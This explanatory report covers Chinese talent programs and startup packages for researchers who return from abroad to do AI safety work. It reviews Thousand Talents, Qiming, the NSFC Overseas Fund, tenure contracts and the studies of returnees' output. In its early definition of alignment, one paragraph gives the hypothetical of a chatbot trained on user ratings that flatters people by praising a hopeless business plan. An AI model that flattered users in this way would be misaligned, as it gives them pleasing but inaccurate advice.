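# Talent programs and startup packages for returning AI safety faculty in China

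## How China pays to bring researchers home

Since the late 1980s, Chinese ministries, cities and universities have paid researchers who trained abroad to take posts in China. They recruit across science and engineering, and some of the computer scientists who have come back now work on AI safety. A returnee is a researcher from China who earned a doctorate or worked abroad and then took a post in China. A talent program is a government scheme that gives selected researchers money, status or benefits, often on condition that they move. Many returnees have no talent program award, and having one is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

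Chinese academics who study abroad often return, but AI researchers with American doctorates do so much less often. *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi, 2024) uses career records that researchers post in ORCID, an international register of authors. Of those who began their education in China and continued it abroad, 43% ended up working in China. This figure is rough because many academics in both China and the United States never register. For AI, the paper uses a database of people who submit papers to the leading conferences. Of those who finished a doctorate in the United States, 4% went to China in 2019 and 8% in 2022.

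AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. It includes robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), evaluation, misuse and loss of control. It also includes alignment, which is concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, a company might train a chatbot by asking people to score its answers and rewarding the answers that score well. People often like agreement, so the training can produce a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan, even though the company wanted accurate advice. No component has broken, and more training of the same kind can make the problem worse.

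### From the first return schemes to today

China's oldest sizable program dates from 1987, when the State Education Commission, now the Ministry of Education, set up a fund for returning professors, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). By the end of 2003 the fund had paid 144 million yuan to 2,218 people, an average of about 65,000 yuan each. In 1994 the Chinese Academy of Sciences started the Hundred Talents Program for scientists under 45, which eventually provided startup funds of more than 2 million yuan per person. The Education Ministry added a program of short visits in 1996 and the Changjiang Scholar Program of endowed professorships in 1998. The Thousand Talents Plan followed in 2008, and its branch for early-career scientists, Young Thousand Talents, was added in 2010. By October 2019 six national ministries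 and agencies ran 13 programs, and local governments ran at least 183. The count comes from an official website that has since gone offline, and the programs change names so often that the US Department of Defense has stopped updating its lists of them.

### Who pays for what

A new professor can receive money from the central government, a province or city, the university, and sometimes a research institute that provides a second post.

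The national award is mostly research money. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, makes the award through its Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), or Overseas Fund. It pays 1 to 3 million yuan over three years (about $140,000 to $420,000 at the 2024 rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar), according to the fund's 2026 guide for applicants, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南*. A candidate needs a prospective employer to apply, because the host institution, a Chinese university or institute, files the application and later administers the award.

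Some national programs also pay the researcher personally. In the two decades to 2014, according to the National Academies, a full-time Changjiang scholar usually received a settlement allowance of 500,000 to 1 million yuan, an extra 200,000 yuan a year in salary and an apartment of 100 to 200 square metres, on top of more than 2 million yuan in research funds. A part-time Changjiang scholar, who kept a job abroad, got about 300,000 yuan for research and 30,000 yuan for each month spent in China, but no settlement allowance.

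Provinces, cities and even urban districts run their own schemes. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Hongkou launches funding for elite and young international talent* (2026) describes a funding round that the city's Hongkou district opened in January 2026 for senior international professionals and young people from overseas. Local governments tend to help with family needs as well as the job. When Shanghai sought 115 finance staff in New York, Toronto and Singapore in 2009, it promised to take care of housing, schooling and health care. By then, Party committees had pressed cities to announce recruitment targets publicly. Beijing promised 500 people in five years, Guangzhou 300, and the inland city of Jinan 150, which was more than it could manage. Officials who missed their targets reportedly did not suffer for it.

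The university contributes the startup package, which is the money, space, student places and equipment it promises a new faculty member. For example, Dalian University of Technology's *大连理工大学盘锦校区诚邀海内外英才申报2026年海外优青项目* (2026) invites applications to the Overseas Fund through the university's Panjin campus. The campus offers a full professorship, the right to supervise doctoral students and a furnished flat. For the new professor's team, it offers one associate professor, two assistant professors, six postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral places over the first three years. It also matches the university's settlement and startup money one for one.

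Chinese universities ration doctoral places by quota, so a professor with plenty of grant money and no quota cannot build a large group. Much AI research depends on many people running experiments, and for that work the quota may be worth more than the cash.

A second post, at a research institute outside the university, can bring a second salary, though for an AI researcher the institute's engineers and computing clusters may matter more. Such arrangements were common enough by 2020 to worry the authorities. In a notice that year on the use of talent titles, *关于正确认识和规范使用高校人才称号的若干意见*, China's Ministry of Education ordered universities to properly manage outside jobs and pay and to supervise staff with two or more employers more closely. The notice sets no pay scale for second posts. A second post inside China also differs from part-time membership of a talent program, which is held by someone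 who still works abroad. The US government was most concerned about these part-time members.

### A grant that is also a title

Chinese academics call a national award a "talent hat" because the winner keeps the title long after the first payment. *Chinese Universities’ System for Attracting Talent Has Warped Scholastic Incentives* (2019), an opinion article in Caixin Global, describes how institutions rank academics by their hats and set their offers accordingly. Ningxia Normal University, a small school in the north-west, made headlines that year by offering startup grants of up to 20 million yuan, but only to people with certain hats. Caixin Global (2021) reported that selection for a talent program usually brings a job at an elite university, a higher salary and grant funding.

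The practices that the Education Ministry banned in a 2020 notice are the best evidence of how much universities had come to rely on talent titles. The ministry told them to stop advertising posts with a price for each title, making a title a condition of hiring, and tying pay directly to titles. It also banned boxes for titles on project and prize application forms, and told assessors of teaching and academic departments not to count title-holders as a direct measure of quality. Once support ended, holders were in principle to stop using the title, or at least to give its dates. The ministry said that a title recognises achievement at one stage of a career and is not a permanent label.

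Titles continued to influence funding decisions after the notice. The South China Morning Post reported a warning from *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, that senior grant reviewers tend to favour people who already hold titles. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, published complaints that young scholars cultivate influential colleagues and attend conferences to improve their chances of selection, along with proposals to give titles less weight in national funding. A first award therefore makes a second easier to win, which gives employers that want grants a reason to hire people who already have an award.

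In *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined whether the Young Thousand Talents award improves researchers' work. They traced 1,563 winners who came to China between 2011 and 2018, and matched them with scientists who moved there without the award and had the same discipline, a similar career start and similar yearly papers and citations before the move. After moving, the winners published about one more paper a year and received about 18% more citations. The publication gap grew slowly, because both groups spent their first years recruiting students and buying equipment, but it reached about three papers by the sixth year. The award made a larger difference in computer science, among other fields, and a smaller one in mathematics.

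Some of the measured gain probably reflects the selection panels' good judgement rather than their money. Huang and colleagues could match only 555 pairs closely on publications, which they take as a sign that the strongest winners had no equals among those who missed out. The panels may also have seen promise that publication counts do not record. The advantage was smaller for later cohorts, partly because universities had begun making generous offers to returnees without the award, though later winners had also had less time to pull ahead.

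Foreign experience helps academics even without a national title. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology interviewed 36 senior academics and concluded that university policies privilege returnees in hiring, salary, funding and promotion. According to Times Higher Education's *Returnee Chinese researchers 'unfairly privileged' in hiring*, some leading universities recruit only returnees, and a "green channel" lets them skip career steps required of home-trained colleagues. Interviews with 36 people cannot show how widespread this preference is, but the ministry thought it common enough to forbid. In its 2020 notice, the ministry told universities not to make study or work abroad a condition of recruitment.

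### The contract, from hiring to review

*The tenure track employment system in colleges and universities in China* (Wang and Wang, 2024) describes how Chinese universities have adopted a version of the American tenure track since the 1990s. A neuroscience institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai introduced the "up or out" contract in 1999, and Peking University followed in 2003. The usual contract gives an assistant professor six years to earn promotion to associate professor, which brings a long-term post. Those who are not promoted in that time must leave.

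Sixth Tone's *Up or Out* (2024) describes how this works in practice. The university provides a housing subsidy, some research money and often a place for the children at an affiliated school. In return it expects papers in listed journals, outside grants and teaching. Meeting the published criteria may not be enough, because candidates compete for a limited number of posts. They also have less time than their contracts suggest. A teaching assistant (the lowest academic rank in China) who started at Soochow University in March 2021 had until March 2027 under her contract, but the promotion calendar required her to submit everything by the end of 2025. Only a few dozen institutions, including most of the elite ones, apply the system in full. A few hundred use a milder form, such as withholding the housing subsidy from those who fall short.

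Some universities split the period before the promotion decision into separate terms. In Sixth Tone's *My Years as a Member of China’s Academic Underclass* (2021), a returnee with an American doctorate described a contract at a leading university in the south with two three-year terms, followed by promotion or departure. Others require a second review. Springer Nature Communities' *Aspirations and Anxieties in China’s Up-or-Out University Culture* mentions a southern university where staff face one up-or-out review as assistant professors and another as associate professors.

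A researcher with a strong award can be hired on better terms than these. The Dalian offer, for example, is for a full professorship with *shiye bianzhi*, a place on the state payroll, which is more secure than a six-year contract. The two kinds of hire also receive very different funding. An economist at Fudan University told Sixth Tone that she began with a startup grant of 150,000 yuan and later won 240,000 yuan in youth funding. Economists need less equipment than engineers, but that explains only part of the gap between her funding and the Overseas Fund's.

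Even long-term posts have become less secure. At the end of July 2026, Tongji University in Shanghai announced that it would review staff without tenure every three years and tenured staff every six, with an interim review halfway; those who fail could face a pay cut, demotion or dismissal. Times Higher Education's *‘An earthquake in Chinese academia’* (2026) called this the abolition of tenure. But Chau (2026), in *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?*, writes that long-term appointments still exist at Tongji, though keeping one now depends on passing the reviews. She expects other universities to copy the policy, while an anonymous Chinese scholar quoted by Times Higher Education thinks it may not outlast the current president.

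### Two questions about the returnees

Did US scrutiny slow or speed the return of researchers who work on AI safety in China? And were they already doing alignment research before they returned, or did they start afterward?

Investigations and disclosure rules may push some researchers to leave US laboratories, but they may also deter those who still depend on US grants from signing with a Chinese program. A researcher's own explanation is better evidence of why they moved than the date of the move. The Justice Department began its campaign of prosecutions in 2018, but the pandemic and the growth of Chinese research budgets came in the same years, so a move after 2018 does little by itself to show that US scrutiny was the cause.

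The published record is more helpful on the other question, whether a returnee brought a safety agenda home. A research agenda is the set of questions and methods that a group pursues over several years, as shown by its papers. A returnee brought a safety agenda home if they published safety papers before the move and continued that line of work after it. A single robustness paper from a doctoral thesis, with no follow-up, does not meet this test, nor does joining a safety program run by colleagues.

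In the English wording of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)* (2026), the Overseas Fund supports scholars in "independently selecting research directions", so a winner may continue with an old subject or drop it.

The career system gives researchers a reason to keep working on the same subject. Huang and colleagues found that scientists who changed research direction were somewhat less likely to publish more than the median of their peers over the next five years, and much less likely to be cited more. Scientists who took on new collaborators tended to do better on both measures. The analysis pools award-winners with matched scientists who never moved, so it describes the risk of changing subject in general, not the risk for returnees in particular. It also predates the surge of interest in large language models,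 and someone who moved into alignment just as the field took off may have gained citations by switching. Still, an assistant professor with a review due in three years has good reason to stay with a subject on which they already publish.

A paper can appear a year or more after the work behind it, so an article published in a researcher's first months at a Chinese university may report research done abroad. If it does, it belongs to the period before the move. A researcher's methods and research agenda can also come from different places. A returnee who learned reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) in London or Pittsburgh and first applied it to alignment in Beijing brought the skill from abroad but began the safety agenda in China.

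## The Thousand Talents Plan and its replacement, Qiming

The Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 as a Communist Party campaign to bring senior scientists back to China permanently. Li Yuanchao, the new head of the Party's Organization Department, thought the Party could persuade people to move full-time, which few had done under the Education Ministry's Changjiang professorships. The Party's Central Leading Group for the Coordination of Talent Work ran the plan, which aimed to recruit 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55.

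Most of the early recruits kept their jobs abroad. The plan offered only full-time posts at first, but its organisers soon added part-time ones. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, cited by the National Academies, 73.5% were part-time. Thousands of researchers eventually joined on terms that brought them to China for only two or three months a year.

### Full-time and part-time terms

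A full-time participant received 3.5 million yuan for research, a settlement payment of 1 to 1.5 million yuan and an extra 400,000 yuan a year in salary. A part-time participant received 500,000 yuan for research, 30,000 yuan for each month in China and an apartment, but no settlement payment. These are the National Academies' figures for the period up to 2014, and other accounts differ. *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees* gives a minimum of 10 million yuan for setting up a laboratory, which may include money from the employer.

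The part-time terms were better than they look because part-time recruits kept a foreign salary and a working laboratory, while full-time recruits gave up both and had to start again in China.

The National Academies trace US concern about part-time participants to their regular travel. They can take knowledge to China on every visit, while a scientist who studies in the United States and then goes home does so only once. They may also set up a second laboratory in China that mirrors their American one. Recruiting scientists away from US universities is legal, but researchers with US government funding may break the law if they fail to disclose their Chinese posts. The China Initiative, the Justice Department's prosecution campaign from 2018 to 2022, targeted such cases.

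### The branch for young scientists

Young Thousand Talents required its winners to work in China full-time. *Bootstrapping Science?*, a preliminary draft by Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022), describes the rules and the selection process. Candidates had to be under 40 and to have held a research or teaching post at a well-regarded institution abroad. The prospective employer submitted the application. Experts then reviewed the files and interviewed candidates, and the plan's central office and a steering group on overseas recruitment jointly made the final choice.

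A winner personally received 500,000 yuan, which Times Higher Education describes as tax-exempt, and could apply for a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. The Overseas Fund now pays grants in the same range.

The program grew quickly, from 152 people chosen out of 1,035 applicants in 2011 to 1,228 out of 6,604 in 2017. About 22% of applicants succeeded over the period. Ash and colleagues checked the winners' web pages and CVs and found that 506 of the 3,589, or 14%, had not taken up the post as announced.

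The official criteria for the Young Thousand Talents award asked for a doctorate from a prestigious overseas university, but 39% of winners had earned theirs in China and 34% in the United States. Most of those with Chinese doctorates had gone abroad afterward for postdoctoral research. The award is therefore good evidence that someone worked abroad, but weak evidence that they studied there.

### Who accepted and who declined

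The most detailed study of whom the program attracted is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (2023), published in *Science* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang. They began with the 721 winners in the first four cohorts, chosen between 2011 and 2013, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. They selected 339 who had foreign doctorates, accepted the offer and worked in China for at least five years, and compared them with 73 people who declined and stayed abroad.

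Stanford University SCCEI's summary, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, gives the number who accepted as 399. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's figure caption, reprinted in Yirka (2023), *China's Young Thousand Talents program found to be largely successful*, gives 339.

Those who declined had stronger records. They had published an average of 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39 for those who accepted. About 89% of them held faculty posts abroad, compared with 14% of those who accepted, and their research grants averaged $30,365 a year, compared with $4,439 (in 2010 dollars). Shi, Liu and Wang also ranked both groups among early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. By number of papers, those who accepted ranked around the top 15% and those who declined around the top 10%.

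The difference in output is modest compared with the difference in jobs. Most of those who accepted were postdoctoral researchers or research fellows when the offer came, according to the University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2023), where Wang teaches. People in such jobs rarely hold large grants of their own, so the difference in jobs partly explains the gap in grants. Wang told Times Higher Education that the program was much less attractive to researchers who could already fund their own work abroad.

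One group has only 73 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparison also leaves out scientists who never applied, who may include the most successful. But a gap of 75 percentage points in faculty posts is too large to be due to chance. The program mainly recruited able people who did not yet have a laboratory and offered them one.

### What returnees published afterward

For the second part of the study, Shi, Liu and Wang compared the 339 returnees with 419 scientists who had stayed at universities abroad. Both groups had attended college in China and earned doctorates in the same fields, at the same foreign universities, at about the same time. The researchers shifted the publication data by two years so that work done before the move would not count as work done in China.

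The returnees later published 27% more papers than their peers, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They published slightly fewer papers as first author but 144% more as last author. In most laboratory sciences, the first author does most of the work and the last author runs the group.

Much of this gain came from larger budgets and teams. With funding and team size held constant, the returnees published 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their peers, down from 2.4 times. In total publications, they "barely outperformed" their peers, according to the study as quoted by Times Higher Education.

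Controlling for funding and team size shrinks the gain because money and staff are the main things a returnee acquires by moving. The award pays for a laboratory, and Chinese universities have many science students to work in it, whose papers list the professor as last author. Comparing a returnee with a peer who has an equally large team therefore leaves out most of the benefit of the move. The smaller figure indicates only whether scientists in China publish more than equally well-equipped scientists abroad, and even that is uncertain because scientists who publish a lot also attract more money and students.

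Last authorship is reasonable evidence that a returnee had begun to run a group. Ash and colleagues also found that, after moving, winners more often appeared as last author alongside junior colleagues. SCCEI further suggests that the returnees were more likely to be pursuing their own research agendas. The counts cannot establish this, because a professor can be last author on papers whose subject came from a funder, a senior colleague or a former supervisor abroad. In mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, authors are often listed alphabetically, in which case the last position does not show who led the work.

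Ash and colleagues find a less favourable result for winners from the same years. The winners' output fell for about three years after they moved, while they set up their laboratories. In years four to six it was 13.5% higher than the comparison group's, just enough to make up for the early loss.

The results probably differ because the studies counted different people. Shi, Liu and Wang included only people who stayed in China for at least five years, which excludes anyone who had a bad experience and soon left. Ash and colleagues included winners with Chinese doctorates and, in their main estimate, winners who never took up the post. They also used a different comparison group, made up of scientists with Chinese surnames and experience abroad, and the selection rules did not require these scientists to have stayed abroad.

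The *Science* paper's 27% also combines the effect of the award with the effect of working in China. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the award's effect by comparing recipients with researchers who had moved to China without the award, and they still found a gain.

The returnees' new colleagues benefited too. Ash and colleagues estimate that existing researchers in departments that received a winner eventually published about 0.6 more papers each. Because these researchers did not report more grant funding, and the effect came from recruits with foreign doctorates, Ash and colleagues conclude that the newcomers passed on knowledge. If they are right, a returnee may influence a department beyond their own research group.

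### Why the early cohorts may not predict AI hiring

The scientists of 2011 to 2013 were mostly choosing between running their own laboratory in China and taking a junior position in someone else's abroad. An AI researcher today can also join a company that offers far more pay and computing power than a university. The *Science* paper is of little use for understanding that choice, because everyone in its matched comparison group had stayed in academia.

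The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, where research needs equipment and large teams, as Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* reported. Returnees in mathematics and theoretical physics did not outpublish their peers. AI includes both kinds of work. Training and testing large models takes engineers and expensive computers, so a returnee doing that might gain as much from a generous package as a chemist does, while one who proves theorems about learning algorithms might gain very little.

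Publication counts are a poor measure of success in AI. The study measured quality by journal, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. They may also have their greatest effect through software or a method that a company adopts.

Conditions in the United States have changed as well. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), a survey of young scientists, found that the share who expected to stay in the country had fallen by 21 percentage points. Barely half still expected to remain in academia. These are intentions, and many who hope to leave will stay or go somewhere other than China. But if faculty posts in America have become harder to get or less attractive, a Chinese offer may now appeal to some of the stronger candidates who would have declined it in 2012.

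China could also afford to recruit on a larger scale. Young Thousand Talents took less than 0.5% of the country's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. Shi, Liu and Wang suggested expanding the program, but it no longer existed under that name by the time their paper appeared.

### The end of the public lists

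Young Thousand Talents published its winners' names for most of its existence. The organisers never released a full list for the senior branch, but they promoted the plan as a whole and gave its members great prestige.

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, amid US investigations of scientists. In 2019 it merged five parts of the plan, including Young Thousand Talents and the part-time branch, into the High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. The National Academies link this change to the Trump administration's interest in participants. The government has not published lists of winners under the new name, and old pages have disappeared from the plan's website. Ash and colleagues had to recover the names for 2011 to 2017 from the Wayback Machine. Huang and colleagues assembled lists up to 2018, except for 2014.

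Without lists, nobody can easily repeat these studies for people hired since. It is also now hard to tell whether a particular professor has an award. For a recent recruit, the usual evidence is an announcement by the holder or the employer, but a recruit without one may still have an award.

China still openly recruits some foreign scientists on part-time terms. A guide for applicants, *2025年度国家外国专家项目申报指南* (2025), lists AI as one of four priority fields for a national program for foreign experts. Universities, research institutes and companies can all apply. Each approved project receives 500,000 yuan, and the expert has to spend only about two months in China over the whole project. The terms closely resemble those of the old part-time branch, though it is unclear whether the program grew out of the 2019 merger. Most members of the Thousand Talents Plan, however, were Chinese nationals.

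### What Reuters found about Qiming

In August 2023 Reuters reported that China had quietly revived the Thousand Talents Plan under a new name and format. The main replacement was Qiming, which means "enlightenment". The longer version of the report, published by the South China Morning Post as *Tech war*, draws on recruiters' advertisements, anonymous sources and more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023.

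The strongest evidence about Qiming comes from documents. National and local policy papers place the program under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a person with direct knowledge of it said the same. The documents also show that thousands of people had applied, though Reuters could not determine how many had been recruited.

Local governments worked hard to find candidates. In a 2021 directive, Huzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, promised employers up to 1.5 million yuan if Qiming accepted someone they had recommended. But not everyone who won an award moved to China. Zhuji, a smaller city in the same province, reported in October 2022 that it had more than 200 applicants for talent programs, mainly Qiming. Only eight of its successful candidates from the previous year had returned to China.

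The best-known figure for Qiming, a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan, comes from three unnamed people, who also mentioned subsidies for buying a home. The bonus is several times the settlement payment under the Thousand Talents Plan. But if the figure includes research money, Qiming is no more generous than the old plan, which paid a full-time recruit 4.5 to 5 million yuan in research funds and settlement payment combined.

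Two of the sources said Qiming recruits in "sensitive" or "classified" areas such as semiconductors. One said most of those selected had studied at top American universities and held at least one doctorate. Qiming does not publicise its winners, and Reuters found no mention of it on central government websites, which the sources attributed to its sensitivity. Neither the ministry nor the State Council's press office answered questions about it.

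Recruiters' advertisements are the least reliable evidence because recruiters have an incentive to exaggerate. One headhunting firm offered researchers up to 15 million yuan each through Qiming and a related program called Huoju, or Torch. It also promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Reuters does not report that anyone received such sums.

### Does Qiming recruit AI professors?

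Reuters found that the Beijing Institute of Technology's website listed an associate professor in its school of integrated circuits as a 2021 Qiming recipient. He had earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and worked on semiconductors. His award shows that the program reaches university staff as well as company engineers, but it is a single case and not in AI.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. A recruiter's unsigned page, *Application conditions and scope*, advertises a 2025 round with separate tracks for innovators, entrepreneurs and young people. It describes the innovation track as placing researchers in leading Chinese companies to work on problems the companies set. This would suit a program run by an industry ministry and make the track a poor fit for a professor who wants to choose a research agenda. But the page is not an official source, and the youth track may work differently.

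Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed successor, a "New Thousand Talents Program" through which the city of Beijing would recruit 1,000 leading scientists in AI and other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells intelligence on threats of this kind to companies and governments, so its claim needs confirmation from an official document.

It is therefore unknown whether Qiming has recruited professors who work on AI, or on AI safety in particular. Universities are much more open about the Overseas Fund. For example, Tsinghua SIGS's *清华大学深圳国际研究生院诚邀全球英才依托申报2025年度海外优青* publicly invited scientists abroad to apply for the 2025 round through the university's graduate school in Shenzhen.

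## The national fund for young scientists returning from abroad

The Overseas Fund pays for young scientists' first three years of research after they move to China. NSFC began it in 2021, according to The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* (2025), and it serves much the same purpose as Young Thousand Talents did. NSFC publishes the rules each year, so researchers abroad can check whether they qualify before they contact a university. Foreigners with no Chinese ancestry can also apply.

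### The rules for 2026

NSFC accepts either an employment contract or a letter of intent from the host institution, so a researcher can apply while still working abroad. Hosts must register with NSFC, but an unregistered university or institute can ask to register for this purpose. This allows newly founded AI institutes to recruit through the fund too.

Applicants must have a doctorate, have been born on or after 1 January 1986, and do research mainly in the natural sciences or engineering. NSFC's birth date cutoff for 2025 was 1 January 1985, so the age limit stays at about 40 from year to year.

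The work requirement is harder to meet. Between receiving the doctorate and 15 June 2026, an applicant should normally have worked abroad for at least 36 consecutive months in a formal teaching or research post. The employer can be a well-known university, a research institute or a company's research laboratory. AI researchers can therefore qualify after three years at a technology company without having held a university post. Internships during the doctorate do not count, nor does time abroad when the applicant also held a paid post in China.

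People who have already moved can apply if they started work in China on or after 1 January 2025. Someone who started that January could therefore apply as late as June 2026, almost a year and a half later. So an Overseas Fund award listed on a professor's web page does not show that the award brought them to China, though the prospect of one may have helped.

The online system opened to applicants on 10 April 2026, and hosts had to review and submit applications by 15 June. Hosts review more than academic work, and NSFC's 2025 application form requires them to report what they found about any intellectual property disputes, non-compete clauses, confidentiality agreements and outside paid jobs. A researcher leaving a commercial AI laboratory may have to settle such matters before a university will stamp the form.

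Successful applicants receive grants of 1 to 3 million yuan. After NSFC notifies them of the award, they must resign from their foreign jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years. This prevents them from holding jobs in China and abroad at the same time, as part-time members of the Thousand Talents Plan did. The East is Read presents the requirement as an answer to critics of such dual appointments.

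### A postdoc who falls two weeks short

Suppose a researcher earns a doctorate in machine learning from a Canadian university in June 2023 and begins a postdoc in Toronto on 1 July. By 15 June 2026 the researcher has worked for about 35.5 months, two weeks short of the required 36.

The researcher can still apply, but only under an exception that lets NSFC relax the work requirement for people who earned their doctorate abroad and have particularly outstanding achievements. The guide doesn't define "particularly outstanding" or set a minimum number of months. Being two weeks short may do little harm to a strong application, but the researcher has to meet a higher standard than a colleague who started work a month earlier.

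The same researcher could not apply in 2026 with a Chinese doctorate, because the exception covers only doctorates earned abroad. It also excludes foreign doctorates from joint programs with Chinese universities. Leaving Toronto for a job in China in January 2026 would not have helped, because the count would have stopped at about 30 months.

New AI graduates can qualify only through the exception. Someone who finished a doctorate in the summer of 2025 had less than a year of work abroad by the 2026 deadline. A graduate with well-known conference papers may persuade the reviewers. Others can stay abroad until they have worked for three years, or go to China at once and rely on university funding and smaller national grants.

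Graduates who move to China right after finishing their degrees will never reach 36 months of work abroad, and they have little time to apply under the exception. Between the ordinary 2025 round and the 2026 round, NSFC made the earliest allowed return date a year later. If it does so again, people who took jobs in China in 2025 won't be able to apply in 2027.

The fund therefore favours people who have worked abroad for several years after their doctorate. They have had time to start a research agenda, so they are more likely to bring one home. But a researcher who spends three years as a postdoc on someone else's project, or in a company that sets the topics, may gain skills without developing their own agenda.

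### The extra round of July 2025

The ordinary 2025 round closed on 15 April. On 30 July, NSFC announced an extra round that offered the same grants but gave applicants until 15 September to complete the required 36 months of work. A postdoc who reached 36 months in June, too late for the ordinary round, could apply to the extra one.

According to China CDC's *Invitation to Apply for the 2025 National Natural Science Foundation of China* (2025), a call from the country's disease control agency, spring applicants could apply again only if a cut-off date had made them ineligible the first time. This excluded applicants whom reviewers had rejected. Anyone who had applied that year to another national talent program at the same level was also ineligible.

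Universities had to find candidates quickly. The Shanghai Municipal Government published Tongji University's invitation on 5 August, less than a week after the announcement (*Tongji University opens applications for new round of Excellent Young Scholars Fund*, 2025). Peking University, Renmin University and Jilin University also published calls, and China CDC asked for CVs by 24 August.

The East is Read links the extra round to the Trump administration's cuts to American research funding. NSFC said only that it wanted to attract more young scientists from overseas. The timing fits the first explanation, and there were many people to recruit. A US government survey in 2023 found that 83% of China-born scientists and engineers who had earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States.

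But the extra round was also open to people who had been working in China since January 2024, a year before the Trump administration took office, so some of the money may have gone to scientists who moved for reasons unrelated to the cuts. NSFC did not disclose how much it added, so the size of the recruitment drive is also unclear.

### No public count of winners

There appear to be no public figures for how many people apply to the Overseas Fund, how many win, or how many of them are computer scientists. NSFC publishes such figures for other grants. Its 2025 accounts, published in July 2026, list the number of applications and awards in each scientific department for two of its largest programs.

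The accounts also show 3.4 billion yuan spent on high-level scientific talent and another 2 billion on "talent projects" and similar work. The Overseas Fund may come under one of these headings, but the accounts do not name it, so they cannot be used to estimate the number of winners.

Other official records leave the fund out too. A table from the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists, by type of grant, the 5,484 NSFC projects that the city's researchers won in 2025. The Overseas Fund is not among the types, and the listed types add up exactly to the total, so the city seems to have left the fund out of the total as well. *Review of Application and Funding of National Natural Science Foundation of China* (2025), by Wen, Yang and Sun, who have posts at NSFC, covers one branch of information science for 2024. It counts nine kinds of grant, but not the Overseas Fund.

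Results for 2026 are no more informative. On 26 August, NSFC announced that it would fund more than 69,560 projects that year, according to Jin's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. Jin gives figures for the main programs but none for the Overseas Fund.

As a result, nobody outside NSFC can say how hard the award is to win. The success rate under Young Thousand Talents is a poor guide because the rules, budget and applicant pool have all changed since. Nobody can measure what share of the money goes to AI either, let alone AI safety.

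### The applicant chooses the topic

On the 2025 NSFC form, applicants to the Overseas Fund write a title and choose one of ten broad areas, such as mathematics, medicine or information science. They then select a narrower field and can add five keywords. An alignment researcher would probably choose information science and could put "alignment" in the title.

The form gives past work at least as much weight as future plans. Applicants can write up to 4,000 words on their main achievements and another 4,000 on the research they intend to do in China, including the team and equipment they will need. NSFC tells them to focus the abstract on their achievements and describe the plans briefly. They can also list up to five recent publications as their best work, and ten others.

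A researcher with a strong record in reinforcement learning could win the award with a plan to begin work on alignment. Reviewers would judge the record more than the plan, so the award would not show that NSFC had decided to support alignment. The application would be better evidence, because it would state what the researcher planned to study. But applicants rarely publish their applications, so their papers are usually the only way to learn what they planned.

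NSFC's 2025 and 2026 guides do not prioritize any topic within science and engineering. Some hosts suggest their own fields, and AI is a common choice even at institutions outside computing. China CDC listed it with microbiology and immunology. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round* (2025), a call from the city's university of traditional Chinese medicine, lists AI alongside biomedicine and advanced materials. The Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked for specialists in the mathematical theory of AI and in cryptography.

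None of these three calls mentions AI safety or alignment, but the sample is small, and a department with an established safety group might word its call differently. A host that advertises for "artificial intelligence" can still hire a safety researcher, and the omission doesn't hurt the applicant as long as the reviewers think the work is good.

### Grants for young scientists in China

NSFC's other national grants for young scientists are categories A, B and C of its Young Scientists Fund. NSFC introduced these names in 2025 as part of an effort to stop academics from treating the grants as "talent hats", or titles that confer status. For the 2026 round, it accepted applications for all three from 1 to 20 March, before the Overseas Fund opened.

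Category C is the usual starting point. It pays 300,000 yuan, generally over three years, and does not require applicants to have worked abroad. Postdocs on shorter projects receive 100,000 or 200,000 yuan. In a survey for NSFC's 2025 accounts, 89% of category C holders said it was the first national project they had led.

Even this small grant has become difficult to get. In 2025 NSFC approved 24,051 of 167,285 applications, or 14.4%, the lowest rate on record. The information sciences department, which handles most computer science, approved 2,814 of 16,043, or 17.5%, down from 23.1% two years earlier. Most applications had only three expert reviewers, so one harsh or mistaken opinion could cause a good proposal to be rejected. The program's outside evaluators recommended a larger budget or, failing that, smaller grants for more people.

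The government chose to fund many more projects. In *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026*, Li (2026) reported in May that NSFC expected to add about 12,000. By August, the increase in category C had reached 12,046, or 50%, according to Jin. Awards grew faster than applications, so the success rate must have risen, though NSFC has not announced the new rate.

Another change may help people whose safety research crosses disciplines. Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026) describes seven reforms in NSFC's guide for that year. One lets the department for interdisciplinary science accept category C applications, which previously had to go to a single-field department. A researcher who studies how people come to trust AI systems, for instance, might find more suitable reviewers there.

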